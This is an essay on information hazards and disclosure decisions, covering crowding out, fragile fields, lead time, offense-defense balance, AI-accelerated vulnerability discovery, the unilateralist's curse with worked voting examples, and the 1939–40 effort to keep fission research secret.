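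Something like this happened to 80,000 Hours itself. In its early days it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It wasn't confident that this was the best option, but the idea brought easy publicity. Many people still think it is the organisation's main recommendation, although 80,000 Hours has said several times that most people should do something else. The article explains that most people give an organisation very little attention, so they rarely revise a first impression, and that journalists draw on earlier coverage. An organisation also attracts people who agree with its stated views and help entrench them, so some of the founders' most lasting decisions are the ones they make early on, when they know least.

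### Crowding out and poor coordination

When someone announces a project, other people may drop their own plans because the problem seems to be taken care of. 80,000 Hours believes it delayed similar research on careers by others in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to do good. The harm is worse if the announced project never gets going. The organisation has heard from several people who didn't start a local effective altruism group because one already existed, but the existing group then became neglected or inactive.

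The screening group could also deter others from doing useful work by promising an annual audit. If a university laboratory cancels its own planned audit in response, and the group then runs out of money after the first year but leaves its web page up, an outsider would find no recent results and no competing audit. The group would have no reason to think it had prevented the laboratory's audit, because the laboratory had no reason to mention its plan.

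Better evidence about crowding out comes from *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), which used the early deaths of leading life scientists as a natural experiment. After a death, scientists who had never collaborated with the star published more in the star's area, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The increase in publishing averaged 8.6% in an earlier version of the paper, which covered 452 deaths. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star while he or she was alive.

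But papers by the star's own collaborators fell steeply. A prominent scientist therefore seems to draw some people into a subject while keeping others out. Announcing a project might also do both, deterring some researchers while showing students and funders that a neglected question deserves attention. We can't tell from the study which effect would be stronger, because it measures the loss of an established leader, along with that person's skills and grants, rather than the launch of a new project. Crowding out seems most likely where one project is enough, as with an annual audit, and less likely with an open-ended research question, which leaves room for newcomers.

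80,000 Hours also describes the opposite failure, in which qualified people spot a gap and do nothing because they assume someone better will fill it. It advises asking whether others have similar plans and being honest about the chance of following through.

The last pathway covers other failures to coordinate. Three groups might each send a reasonable number of test orders to the same suppliers in the same week, each knowing only about its own. The suppliers might then mistake the sudden increase in suspicious orders for an attack and block all outside testing. The work of avoiding such collisions grows faster than the field does, since five people form 10 pairs who might need to consult each other and ten people form 45. Adding a competent person to a small field therefore makes coordination harder even though it also helps the field, especially if the members don't yet know whom to trust.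 A related danger, the unilateralist's curse, arises when a single optimist can go ahead despite everyone else's doubts.

### What makes a field fragile

A fragile field is a young or contested one in which a single mistake can damage everyone's work. 80,000 Hours lists six conditions that make unintended harm more likely.

| Condition | What one bad project can do | Why a large, settled field suffers less |
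|---|---|---|
| No established reputation or direction | Become the example that outsiders remember | Outsiders already know many better examples |
| Poor feedback | Continue for years because no result contradicts it | Trials or visible failures expose the error |
| No expert consensus | Lead people to judge the topic by whoever works on it | Accepted methods let people judge the work itself |
| Conflict with another group | Give opponents something to use against everyone | Opponents have to answer a large body of sound work |
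| Sensitive information | Spread something harmful before anyone objects | Newcomers can learn from established rules on what to protect |
| Things already going unusually well | Disturb a run of success that luck may have helped | A field doing averagely has as much room to improve as to decline |

A field's size alone makes a large difference to how much harm one terrible paper can do. Suppose a student reads three of the field's papers, picked at random, before deciding whether to take the subject seriously. If one paper is terrible, the student has a 15% chance of reading it in a field of 20 papers and a 0.015% chance in a field of 20,000. The real chances would be higher in both cases because people don't pick papers at random, and a scandal attracts more readers than a sound result.

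The sixth condition is the least convincing. A random disturbance will probably make an unusually successful field more ordinary, but a carefully planned project isn't random. The argument applies best to people who have little idea what effect they will have.

80,000 Hours considers global health relatively safe because the field is very large, people accept it as legitimate, and workers can often measure success. It considers reducing the risk of human extinction more delicate. Policy on transformative artificial intelligence may be the riskiest area it recommends, because people dispute the problem's legitimacy, success is hard to measure, and the work involves coordinating groups with conflicting interests.

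The hydroxychloroquine case complicates this ranking. Medicine is an enormous and settled field, yet one paper held up trials in several countries. Research on preventing Covid-19 was only months old in May 2020, had no expert consensus and was the subject of a political fight, so work on a new question can be fragile even in an established field. Medicine's size did help critics expose the paper within two weeks.

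### Whether the warnings deter useful work

Almost any project could fit one of the six pathways, since every project uses money and attention, most involve some early choices made in ignorance, and all could embarrass somebody. Reckless students won't read the list, and it may lead conscientious ones to conclude that the responsible course is to do nothing. 80,000 Hours accepts much of this. It worries about cautious readers, calls the topic "admittedly demotivating", and says that accidentally discouraging valuable projects is one of its biggest concerns about the article.

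How much this matters depends on how harmful the worst projects are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 careful people and 10 reckless ones are each considering a project. A careful project does one unit of good on average, and a reckless one does five units of harm. If a warning deters 20 of the careful people and only one of the reckless, it prevents 20 units of good and 5 units of harm. The warning would break even only if each reckless project did 20 units of harm. That is conceivable in a fragile field, where, according to the article, the possible harm can equal or exceed the possible good. In a safe field, the same warning would probably do more harm than good.

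The organisation replies that caution should match the stakes. It says someone running a few university events needs little vetting, while someone campaigning for a major change in government policy needs a lot. It also says people who already have the skills, training and contacts should consider taking on risky projects that others should avoid. A widespread belief that a project will do harm is a good reason to stop, but doubts that it will achieve much are little reason to, especially if the doubters haven't thought about it for long. The organisation adds that few people try to solve the most pressing problems, which will remain unsolved unless more people do.

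This is sensible advice, but it relies on readers to judge their own competence, so it will deter overly modest researchers and fail to deter overconfident ones. The article includes no evidence on how many good projects it has deterred, and such evidence would be hard to collect because people seldom announce the projects they decide not to pursue.

Excessive caution also does harm that cautious people don't see. Winters and Schilling call this the "risk of therapeutic inertia", meaning that slow approval of trials can deprive patients of a useful treatment. The COPCOV trial gained approval in only two countries in time for the first waves of Covid-19, although doctors had used the two drugs it tested for decades. Its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to either drug.

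The order-screening researcher might read about all six pathways and decide to leave the testing to someone better qualified. That is probably a good decision if such a person is ready to do it. But if nobody is, the gap in the program stays open, and her caution leaves the suppliers worse off than an imperfect test would have.

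## Judging how dangerous a finding is

The researcher needs a way to compare the harm of publishing the order-screening flaw with the harm of keeping quiet about it. A careful comparison takes time, and few findings warrant one. Convergence Analysis suggests a quick check to identify those that do.

### A quick screen

The screen has two parts, potency and "counterfactual rarity". Potency depends on how many people the information could affect, how badly and for how long. Rarity depends on how few people already have the information or would soon get it anyway.

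A finding that is both potent and known to few people, such as a new way to engineer a virus, is a reason to stop and think before telling anyone. Nobody else may know what a researcher ate for breakfast, but the fact has no potency, so she can share it freely. The possibility of nuclear weapons is extremely potent, but almost everyone knows about it, so people who want to reduce the danger do better to control nuclear materials than to hide the idea.

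The order-screening flaw is potent because it could let someone who wants to hurt people obtain a dangerous chemical. It is harder to judge how rare knowledge of the flaw is. The researcher found it with a simple test, so somebody else may have found it too. But information can be public and still rare, like a result on page 140 of an unread thesis, and pointing to it could create an attention hazard. Something that fifty specialists know may also be new to everyone likely to misuse it.

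The skill needed to make a finding can fall quickly, so it is no longer safe to assume that few people could find a flaw just because it would once have taken an expert. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 websites used the plugin. This is only one plugin, so it is weak evidence about better-defended software.

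### Lead time

For a detailed assessment, lead time is a better measure than rarity, because most findings would come out eventually. Lead time is how much sooner someone learns something because it was published. If attackers would have found a flaw by themselves in 24 months, publishing it today gives them a lead time of 24 months. The harm publication causes is the extra harm during those months, rather than all the harm the flaw will ever do.

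Publishing a flaw gives the most lead time to the attackers who are least able to find it themselves. It gives defenders lead time too. If the vendor has an audit next month that would probably reveal the flaw, publishing now speeds up the repair by a month at most, which is too little benefit to justify alerting every attacker.

### Who gains more from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it, not other benefits of science such as economic growth, so a paper that makes misuse somewhat easier could still be worth publishing.

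The framework's first question about attackers is whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other. The next is whether they could use it, which requires them to come across the research, understand it and have the means to act on it. Lewis and colleagues add that information is especially hazardous when it substitutes for something attackers lack. For example, a group with plenty of money but no chemist would gain most from the parts of a paper that replace a chemist's expertise.

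Publication helps some attackers much more than others. The least capable can't use a finding, and the most capable would have discovered it without help. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A deep insight helps strong groups that couldn't quite have reached it alone, whereas working code mostly helps weaker ones, since strong groups could write the code themselves after reading the paper.

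Defenders gain from a warning only if they didn't already know about the problem and can do something about it. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse it. Defenders also need people to work on a solution, and a solution has to exist. The flaw may be superficial, or so fundamental that removing it would mean abandoning the system. Finally, the fix has to reach everyone who needs it. The order-screening vendor might correct its program centrally in an afternoon, but if each of several hundred suppliers has to install the correction, some will take months.

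Some defensive findings also help attackers, because a detector's design shows them what to avoid. The researcher's test orders carry the same risk, since a buyer could use them to learn which orders the program stops.

A common argument for publishing is that somebody else will publish soon anyway. Convergence Analysis counts this as a reason to worry less, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude it and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous result, and each publishes because it expects another to. No single paper made much difference, but the result would have stayed private if all ten laboratories had held back.

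The exclusion goes too far if a rival's paper is about to be published, because holding back would then delay the harm by only a few days. But researchers rarely know this much. A named rival with a publication date is good evidence about lead time, while a general feeling that others are close to the same idea is weak evidence.

### Why software flaws are a special case

In 2019, researchers began arguing over whether to release AI models that could write convincing fake news. Several defended release with arguments from computer security, for example that attackers would build the tools anyway and that defenders need to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments work for software because it is unusually easy to fix. The table applies their reasoning to five kinds of finding.

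| Finding | Can defenders fix the weakness? | How the fix reaches people |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Often, within weeks | Automatic updates, or one change to a website |
| A weakness in master-keyed locks | Only by giving up the convenience of a master key | Somebody replaces the locks in each building |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes, but some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine | Health workers treat or vaccinate people one at a time |
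| How to enrich uranium | No, since nothing protects a city adequately from a nuclear bomb | There is no fix to spread |
| How to imitate a voice with AI | Partly, by detecting imitations | Somebody monitors phone calls, or people stop trusting familiar voices |

In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in the master-key systems used by offices, hotels and blocks of flats. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of replacing the locks. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Publishing weaknesses was normal in computer security, where it usually leads to a quick repair, but building owners could do little with the warning except pay for new locks.

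Many harmful uses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which, like the locks, are harder to fix than software. Criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and they can't give up that habit as easily as they can install an update. Attackers can also train an AI system to get past a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argued that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does, but they did not measure how often this happens.

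The same caution applies to work intended to be defensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI research meant to protect society may also speed up attacks, and cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity. A biologist therefore can't assume that a warning will lead to a cure as reliably as a software bug report leads to an update.

### A worked comparison

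*Dual-use decision making* describes the usual way to quantify the danger of research, which is to multiply the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. This gives the expected loss, which researchers can use together with lead time to roughly compare their options.

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a few people already know about the flaw, and attackers in general would find it unaided in 24 months. The expected loss is 0.5 units a month while few people know about the flaw and 2 units a month once it is public. The vendor needs three months to fix it, after which the losses stop. If the researcher stays silent, the vendor learns about the flaw only when attackers in general find it.

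| Choice | The fix takes 3 months | No fix exists (losses over 36 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 3 × 2 = 6 | 36 × 2 = 72 |
| Stay silent | 24 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 = 18 | 24 × 0.5 + 12 × 2 = 36 |
| Tell defenders first | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 36 at best, the same as silence |

If a fix exists, silence is the worst choice. It only postpones the three dangerous months, and it adds two years of smaller losses before them. Telling defenders first, as in coordinated disclosure, does the least harm because the vendor repairs the flaw while few attackers know about it.

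If no fix exists, staying silent does half as much harm as publishing. Publishing gives attackers 24 months of lead time, and each of those months adds 1.5 units of harm, which accounts for the whole difference of 36 units. Telling defenders helps only if they can limit the damage in some other way, and it creates another chance of a leak.

In the example, every supplier installs the fix at once. Suppose instead that they install it steadily over four months, and that attackers learn about the flaw when the fix is announced. On average, half the suppliers are exposed during that time, which adds 4 units of loss (4 × 2 × ½). The total loss from telling defenders first is now 5.5 units, most of it after the vendor has finished the fix. The researcher should therefore find out how quickly suppliers install updates, as well as how quickly the vendor writes them.

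### How AI has changed the estimates

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions under which telling defenders about a flaw first works: attackers must not already know about the flaw, defenders must repair it before attackers rediscover it, and users must install the repair before attackers can work backwards from it to an attack. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet, because attackers can use it to find flaws and to study repairs.

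If AI cut the attackers' 24 months in the example to two, while the fix still took three, telling defenders first would cause 3 units of harm (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2) instead of 1.5. Publishing would still cause 6 units and silence would cause 7, so telling defenders first would remain the best choice, but by a smaller margin.

Attackers may sometimes need only a hint. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a way to exploit a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. He could have used it well before the public fix was available. This weakens the distinction between an attention hazard and a data hazard, because an attacker with a capable AI system can work out the details from the news that a flaw exists. The order-screening researcher could no longer rely on a vague abstract to protect the suppliers.

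Records of real attacks are less alarming so far. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counted 89,749 publicly disclosed software flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. Yet in a sample of 1,417 advisories from one disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. For flaws that attackers used within 90 days of disclosure, the median delay before the US government listed them as exploited was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

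This doesn't rule out that AI has helped attackers. Lbath and colleagues say that defenders may have absorbed many more findings without slowing down, or that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that the records capture. They cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing that the average time from a repair's release to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, before AI was finding flaws in real software. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 was minus seven days, which means that the average attack began before the repair came out. Unlike Lbath and colleagues, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

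The number of people available to make repairs may now matter more than the number of findings. Lbath and colleagues found that software owners had fixed the problems in only 5% to 26% of the reports that outsiders sent in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% in programmes that selected reports carefully. The programmes differed in other ways too, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap. Still, a researcher who assumes her report will start a three-month repair should check that somebody has time to read it.

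A more direct test came in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

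The number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the lower share does not mean that there were fewer attacks. The share falls when firms disclose more flaws that nobody attacks. The result does suggest that disclosing many more flaws gave attackers little help, as Shevlane and Dafoe would expect for software. The size of the effect is uncertain because Anthropic chose the firms, Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and Mosk could not see whether users installed the repairs.

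Biology lacks a comparable record of repairs, and AI is increasing the number of people who could use a finding. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training in the life sciences used AI to match or beat experts at computer-based biology tasks. That lowers the bottom of the Goldilocks zone. AI may also lower the top by helping more people make a paper's discovery without reading it, so we can't tell in general whether a given paper now helps more attackers or fewer. The researchers recognised that their result was an attention hazard. They published it so that people who could prepare for the growing risk would know about it, but left out operational detail.

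### Where the arithmetic breaks down

In practice, every number in the worked example would be a guess, but some guesses matter more than others. If a fix exists, publishing beats silence whether attackers would need six months or sixty, because the difference is half a unit for each month. The choice depends much more on whether a fix exists, so the researcher should spend her time finding that out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to highly uncertain and dangerous decisions. One alternative it describes is to test each option against many possible futures and choose one that does tolerably well across them.

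People can also choose guesses that favour publication. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, gives a reasonable defence of its own publication. It argues that manipulators can already buy services that do this, that defenders would learn more from the measurements than manipulators would, and that withholding them would leave policymakers without evidence. The researchers also withheld the templates that would have made misuse easier. But they were judging their own paper, and almost anyone could make similar arguments for publishing their own work.

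*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Thirty-one acknowledged that the work was dual-use, but only eight of the 54 reported a specific countermeasure, such as notifying the people affected, restricting access or advising defenders.

Rare but enormous losses can overwhelm the rest of the calculation. In the example with a fix, publishing reduced the expected loss by 12 units compared with silence. If publishing also had just a 0.012% chance, or about one in 8,300, of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 100,000 units, that benefit would disappear. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-8,300 chance from a one-in-80,000 chance, so the calculation can't show which choice is better.

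Lewis and colleagues deal with this by comparing worst cases. For the apparently new botulinum toxin, they thought the worst plausible outcome was a new terrorist weapon that would be hard to use on a large scale, so the benefits of at least limited disclosure might outweigh the danger. For the altered mouse virus, the worst outcome was the deliberate release of a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop. They thought disclosure needed stronger arguments in that case, even though raising the alarm was a real benefit.

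Several papers can also be dangerous together when none is dangerous alone. Suppose an attacker needs five pieces of information and has none of them. The first four papers each cause almost no expected loss, so a reviewer who judges them one at a time approves them all. The fifth then looks extremely dangerous, although it may contain no more than the others. Citations can add to the danger too. The biologist Kevin Esvelt argues in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that each link to a public hazard seems nearly harmless, but that together the links make dangerous details easy for everyone to find.

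Small probabilities build up in a similar way. In an interview that a reader quoted in response to Convergence Analysis, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined 100 people who each have an idea with a 1% chance of causing human extinction. Each person might reasonably feel the danger is remote. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one idea causes extinction is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

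AI companies face this problem when they measure "marginal risk", or how much a new model increases danger compared with some baseline. Such comparisons are generally sensible, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, but some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. If each of 20 successive models adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, no single release looks alarming, yet the total risk ends up 2.65 times as high. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. A company could avoid it by always comparing its models with a fixed starting point, such as the technology of 2023, one of the baselines discussed in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

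### Irreversibility and the price of waiting

A researcher can't take back a paper once she has published it. The same is true of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can recall every copy of the weights once they are public. If the researcher waits, she can still choose whether to publish, which is valuable if she may soon learn something that changes her mind.

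Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the order-screening flaw has a fix. With the costs from the table, publishing now has an expected cost of 39 units (6 if there is a fix, 72 if there isn't), and permanent silence has an expected cost of 27 (18 if there is a fix, 36 if there isn't). If she could find out within a month whether a fix exists, she could publish then if it does, at a cost of 6.5, or stay silent if it doesn't, at a cost of 36. That gives an expected cost of 21.25, so waiting a month is better than either immediate choice, even if she doesn't tell the defenders first.

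Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a danger tends to be worse than overestimating it. They also conclude that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable. Waiting is useful mainly because it allows time to get that information.

Waiting also does a little harm each month. In the example with a fix, losses continue at half a unit a month whether or not the researcher is learning anything. After a year they come to 6 units, as much as publishing on the first day would have caused in total, and the flaw is still open. Silence can also be hard to reverse, because more suppliers may buy the faulty program in the meantime, making the eventual repair slower and more expensive. If she decides to wait, she should therefore write down what she expects to learn and the date by which she will decide even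 if she hasn't learned it.

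## Why one researcher should not decide alone

A deadline won't help if the researcher has misjudged the danger, and she may not be the only person who can publish. Suppose four other testers have found the same flaw in the order-screening program. None of the five knows about the others, and all want what is best for the public. Four decide that publishing would do more harm than good, so they say nothing. The fifth disagrees and posts the finding online, which overrides the other four's decision.

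Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, so harmful actions happen too often. In one of their examples, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier called Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

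### How often somebody gets it wrong

The curse doesn't depend on anyone being selfish, careless or biased, as a simple model shows. Let V* be the true value of a project, which is positive if the project does good overall and negative if it does harm. Nobody knows V*. Each of N people makes an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d.

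If the project is harmful, a person approves it only when the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means larger than −V*. Each person therefore correctly holds back with probability F(−V*). All N people hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. One person alone would go ahead 16% of the time. With four people able to act, the chance that at least one of them does is 50% (1 − 0.841⁴). With five it is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%, even though each person is as careful as before. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air, where nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead.

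The risk that someone goes ahead with a harmful project falls quickly as the harm grows relative to people's errors in estimating the project's value. If V* is −2, the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead is only 11%. But even a potentially catastrophic project can go ahead if its value is hard enough to estimate, and the researcher's guesses about lead time and repairs could easily be that uncertain.

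The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse, a problem in auctions. Suppose five companies bid for an oil field worth £100 million, and each bids what it thinks the field is worth. If their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of £10 million, the highest will typically be about £112 million, so the winner overpays. In the same way, if five people estimate the value of a project whose true value is −1, with a standard deviation of 1, the most optimistic will on average estimate it at +0.16. The winning company loses its own money, whereas a mistaken unilateralist may harm everyone they were trying to benefit.

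A group's average estimate usually becomes more accurate as the group grows, because independent errors tend to cancel out, but its highest estimate gets further from the truth. Having more people consider a dangerous finding therefore helps if the decision follows the middle of the group, but makes things worse if any member can act alone on the highest estimate of the benefits.

### Votes and vetoes

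Which mistakes the five people make depends on the rule they use to decide. The table compares a harmful project (V* = −1) with a beneficial one of equal magnitude (V* = +1), again assuming independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule for five people | Chance that the harmful project proceeds | Chance that the good project does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
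| Two objections stop it | 0.3% | 18% |
| One objection stops it | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote does well because the group makes a mistake only if three people make the same one. It also beats letting one member decide for everyone, which gives a 16% chance of either mistake.

A majority vote isn't always the best rule, because going ahead with a harmful project and missing a good one may not be equally bad. If good and harmful projects are equally common, stopping at two objections becomes better than a majority vote once a harmful project is a little over five times as bad as a missed good one. Stopping at a single objection becomes better than waiting for two only when the harmful project is about 150 times as bad. That ratio is plausible for a result that could start a pandemic, but not for most software flaws.

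People can also adopt one of these rules without noticing. A researcher who drops her paper whenever one of five colleagues objects gives each of them a veto, and would lose more than half of her good papers. If she instead keeps asking until somebody approves, she brings back the curse even though she consulted five people.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The table's figures apply only if people err independently, but colleagues often read the same papers and trust the same experts. Suppose the five testers all rely on one report that exaggerates how quickly suppliers install repairs. If their errors are identical, they all approve a project or all reject it. The harmful project then goes ahead 16% of the time, whether five people or five hundred could act.

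Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make voting less useful. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of the five acts falls from 58% to 41%, but the risk under a majority vote rises from 3% to 11%. If the errors are entirely shared, the risk under a vote reaches 16%, the same as for one person deciding alone. Five people offer much more protection if they were trained differently or reached their views separately.

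### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. When any member of a group can act alone, people who want to serve the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They can follow the principle by deliberating, by discounting their own estimates, or by deferring to the group. It doesn't require them to give up whenever somebody disagrees.

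Deliberation means sharing evidence and reasons in the hope of reaching agreement. If one tester knows that the vendor can repair the flaw in a day and another knows that criminals are already using it, both can decide better after they talk. But the five testers don't know who the others are, and looking for them might spread the information they are trying to control. People also go on disagreeing after hearing the same facts. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions can't disagree, but people seldom start from the same assumptions.

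Researchers can benefit from discounting their own estimates of a project's value even if they never speak to each other. A sensible bidder in an auction offers less than she thinks the item is worth, because if she wins, the other bidders probably valued it less. Someone considering a risky project can reason similarly. Her decision changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back, so she should estimate the project's value on the assumption that they have.

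In the paper's example, the true values of projects and the errors in people's estimates both average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, she should go ahead if her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54. Suppose one person's estimate is 0.54. On average, half of any estimate is error, so her best guess of the project's true value is 0.27. The other person's decision to hold back is evidence against the project and lowers her guess by another 0.27, to zero.

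With four people, the threshold rises to about 1. If all four use it, the chance that somebody starts the harmful project falls from 50% to 9%, and the chance that nobody starts the good one rises from under 0.1% to 6%. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people usually can't do the full calculation for real decisions. A rougher version is still useful. If many competent people could have published a finding and none has, the researcher should consider whether they saw a danger that she missed. But they may not have found it, in which case their silence isn't evidence about the danger.

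Deferring means leaving the decision to a group or an institution while keeping one's own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". The arrangement can be arbitrary. For example, if the five testers agreed to let the tallest decide, the most optimistic would no longer have an advantage, although the tallest might have poor judgement. More realistically, they could follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or act only if they believed that a majority would approve. Researchers can also create a new arrangement, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused research on combining DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

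A researcher can imagine how others would vote without contacting them, but people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. Existing institutions may be biased, and national laws can recreate the problem between countries, since the most optimistic country will allow what the others forbid. Restraint by one person also achieves little. When one of five people decides never to act alone, the risk falls only from 58% to 50%, because the other four can still go ahead. The principle works best as a shared norm, which is one reason to agree on it before anyone has a finding to publish.

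### How physicists tried to keep fission secret

Physicists tried to create such a norm in 1939, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* from their letters, cables and later recollections. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried for years that a nuclear chain reaction could lead to a bomb. After news reached New York in January that scientists had split the uranium atom, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep fission research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down a chain reaction he thought was unlikely, while Szilard wanted to prepare as though it would happen.

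On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that bombs might be possible and said he would send a cable if physicists in New York agreed to withhold their results. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles needed to sustain a chain reaction.

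Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but when Szilard and Edward Teller argued against publishing, he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. When he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons that each split released, which would determine whether a chain reaction could work.

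Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Szilard's, cabled a proposal to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr supported the plan, although Bohr doubted that it would work. A competing group in Washington promised to cooperate. Joliot-Curie replied, "my opinion is to publish now".

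On 22 April *Nature* published the French group's estimate of the missing number. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart concludes that the paper led to official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

One group had overridden all the others, as the theory of the curse would predict, but its reasons only partly fit the theory. Joliot-Curie and his colleagues thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. Bohr and Fermi also thought a bomb was unlikely, so the French group wasn't unusually optimistic about the danger. But it doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement, which as far as it knew came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A press report had also wrongly suggested that Americans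 had already announced the main discovery. And the group feared that if others published first, it would struggle to fund its work on nuclear power. That motive is closer to a race than to an honest disagreement about the common good. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

Szilard kept trying. He withheld his own long paper on reactors in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a finished thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had careers to build. Later that spring, Fermi's group found that carbon would be a suitable material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but he did keep it quiet after George Pegram, a respected senior colleague, made the same request.

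German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and turned to a much rarer material that they never got enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though we can't know whether the Germans would have believed it or what they would have achieved with it.

A broader agreement followed in June 1940, after two physicists in California published a result that came close to revealing a route to a bomb. They had missed the connection entirely, rather than been too optimistic about the danger. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which decided whether they could be published. He promised authors that they could eventually publish with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.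 According to the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the system was purely voluntary and still nominally operating in June 1945.

Breit's plan removed some of the reasons the French had for refusing. Physicists no longer had to trust every rival separately, and those who kept quiet could still receive credit. But the war probably did more to win support than the plan's design did. German troops were pursuing the defeated French army, and Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

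The agreement worked so well that the absence of papers became noticeable. By 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had noticed that American journals were no longer printing new papers on nuclear physics, and he correctly inferred that the United States had a secret project, as a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books recounts. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research.

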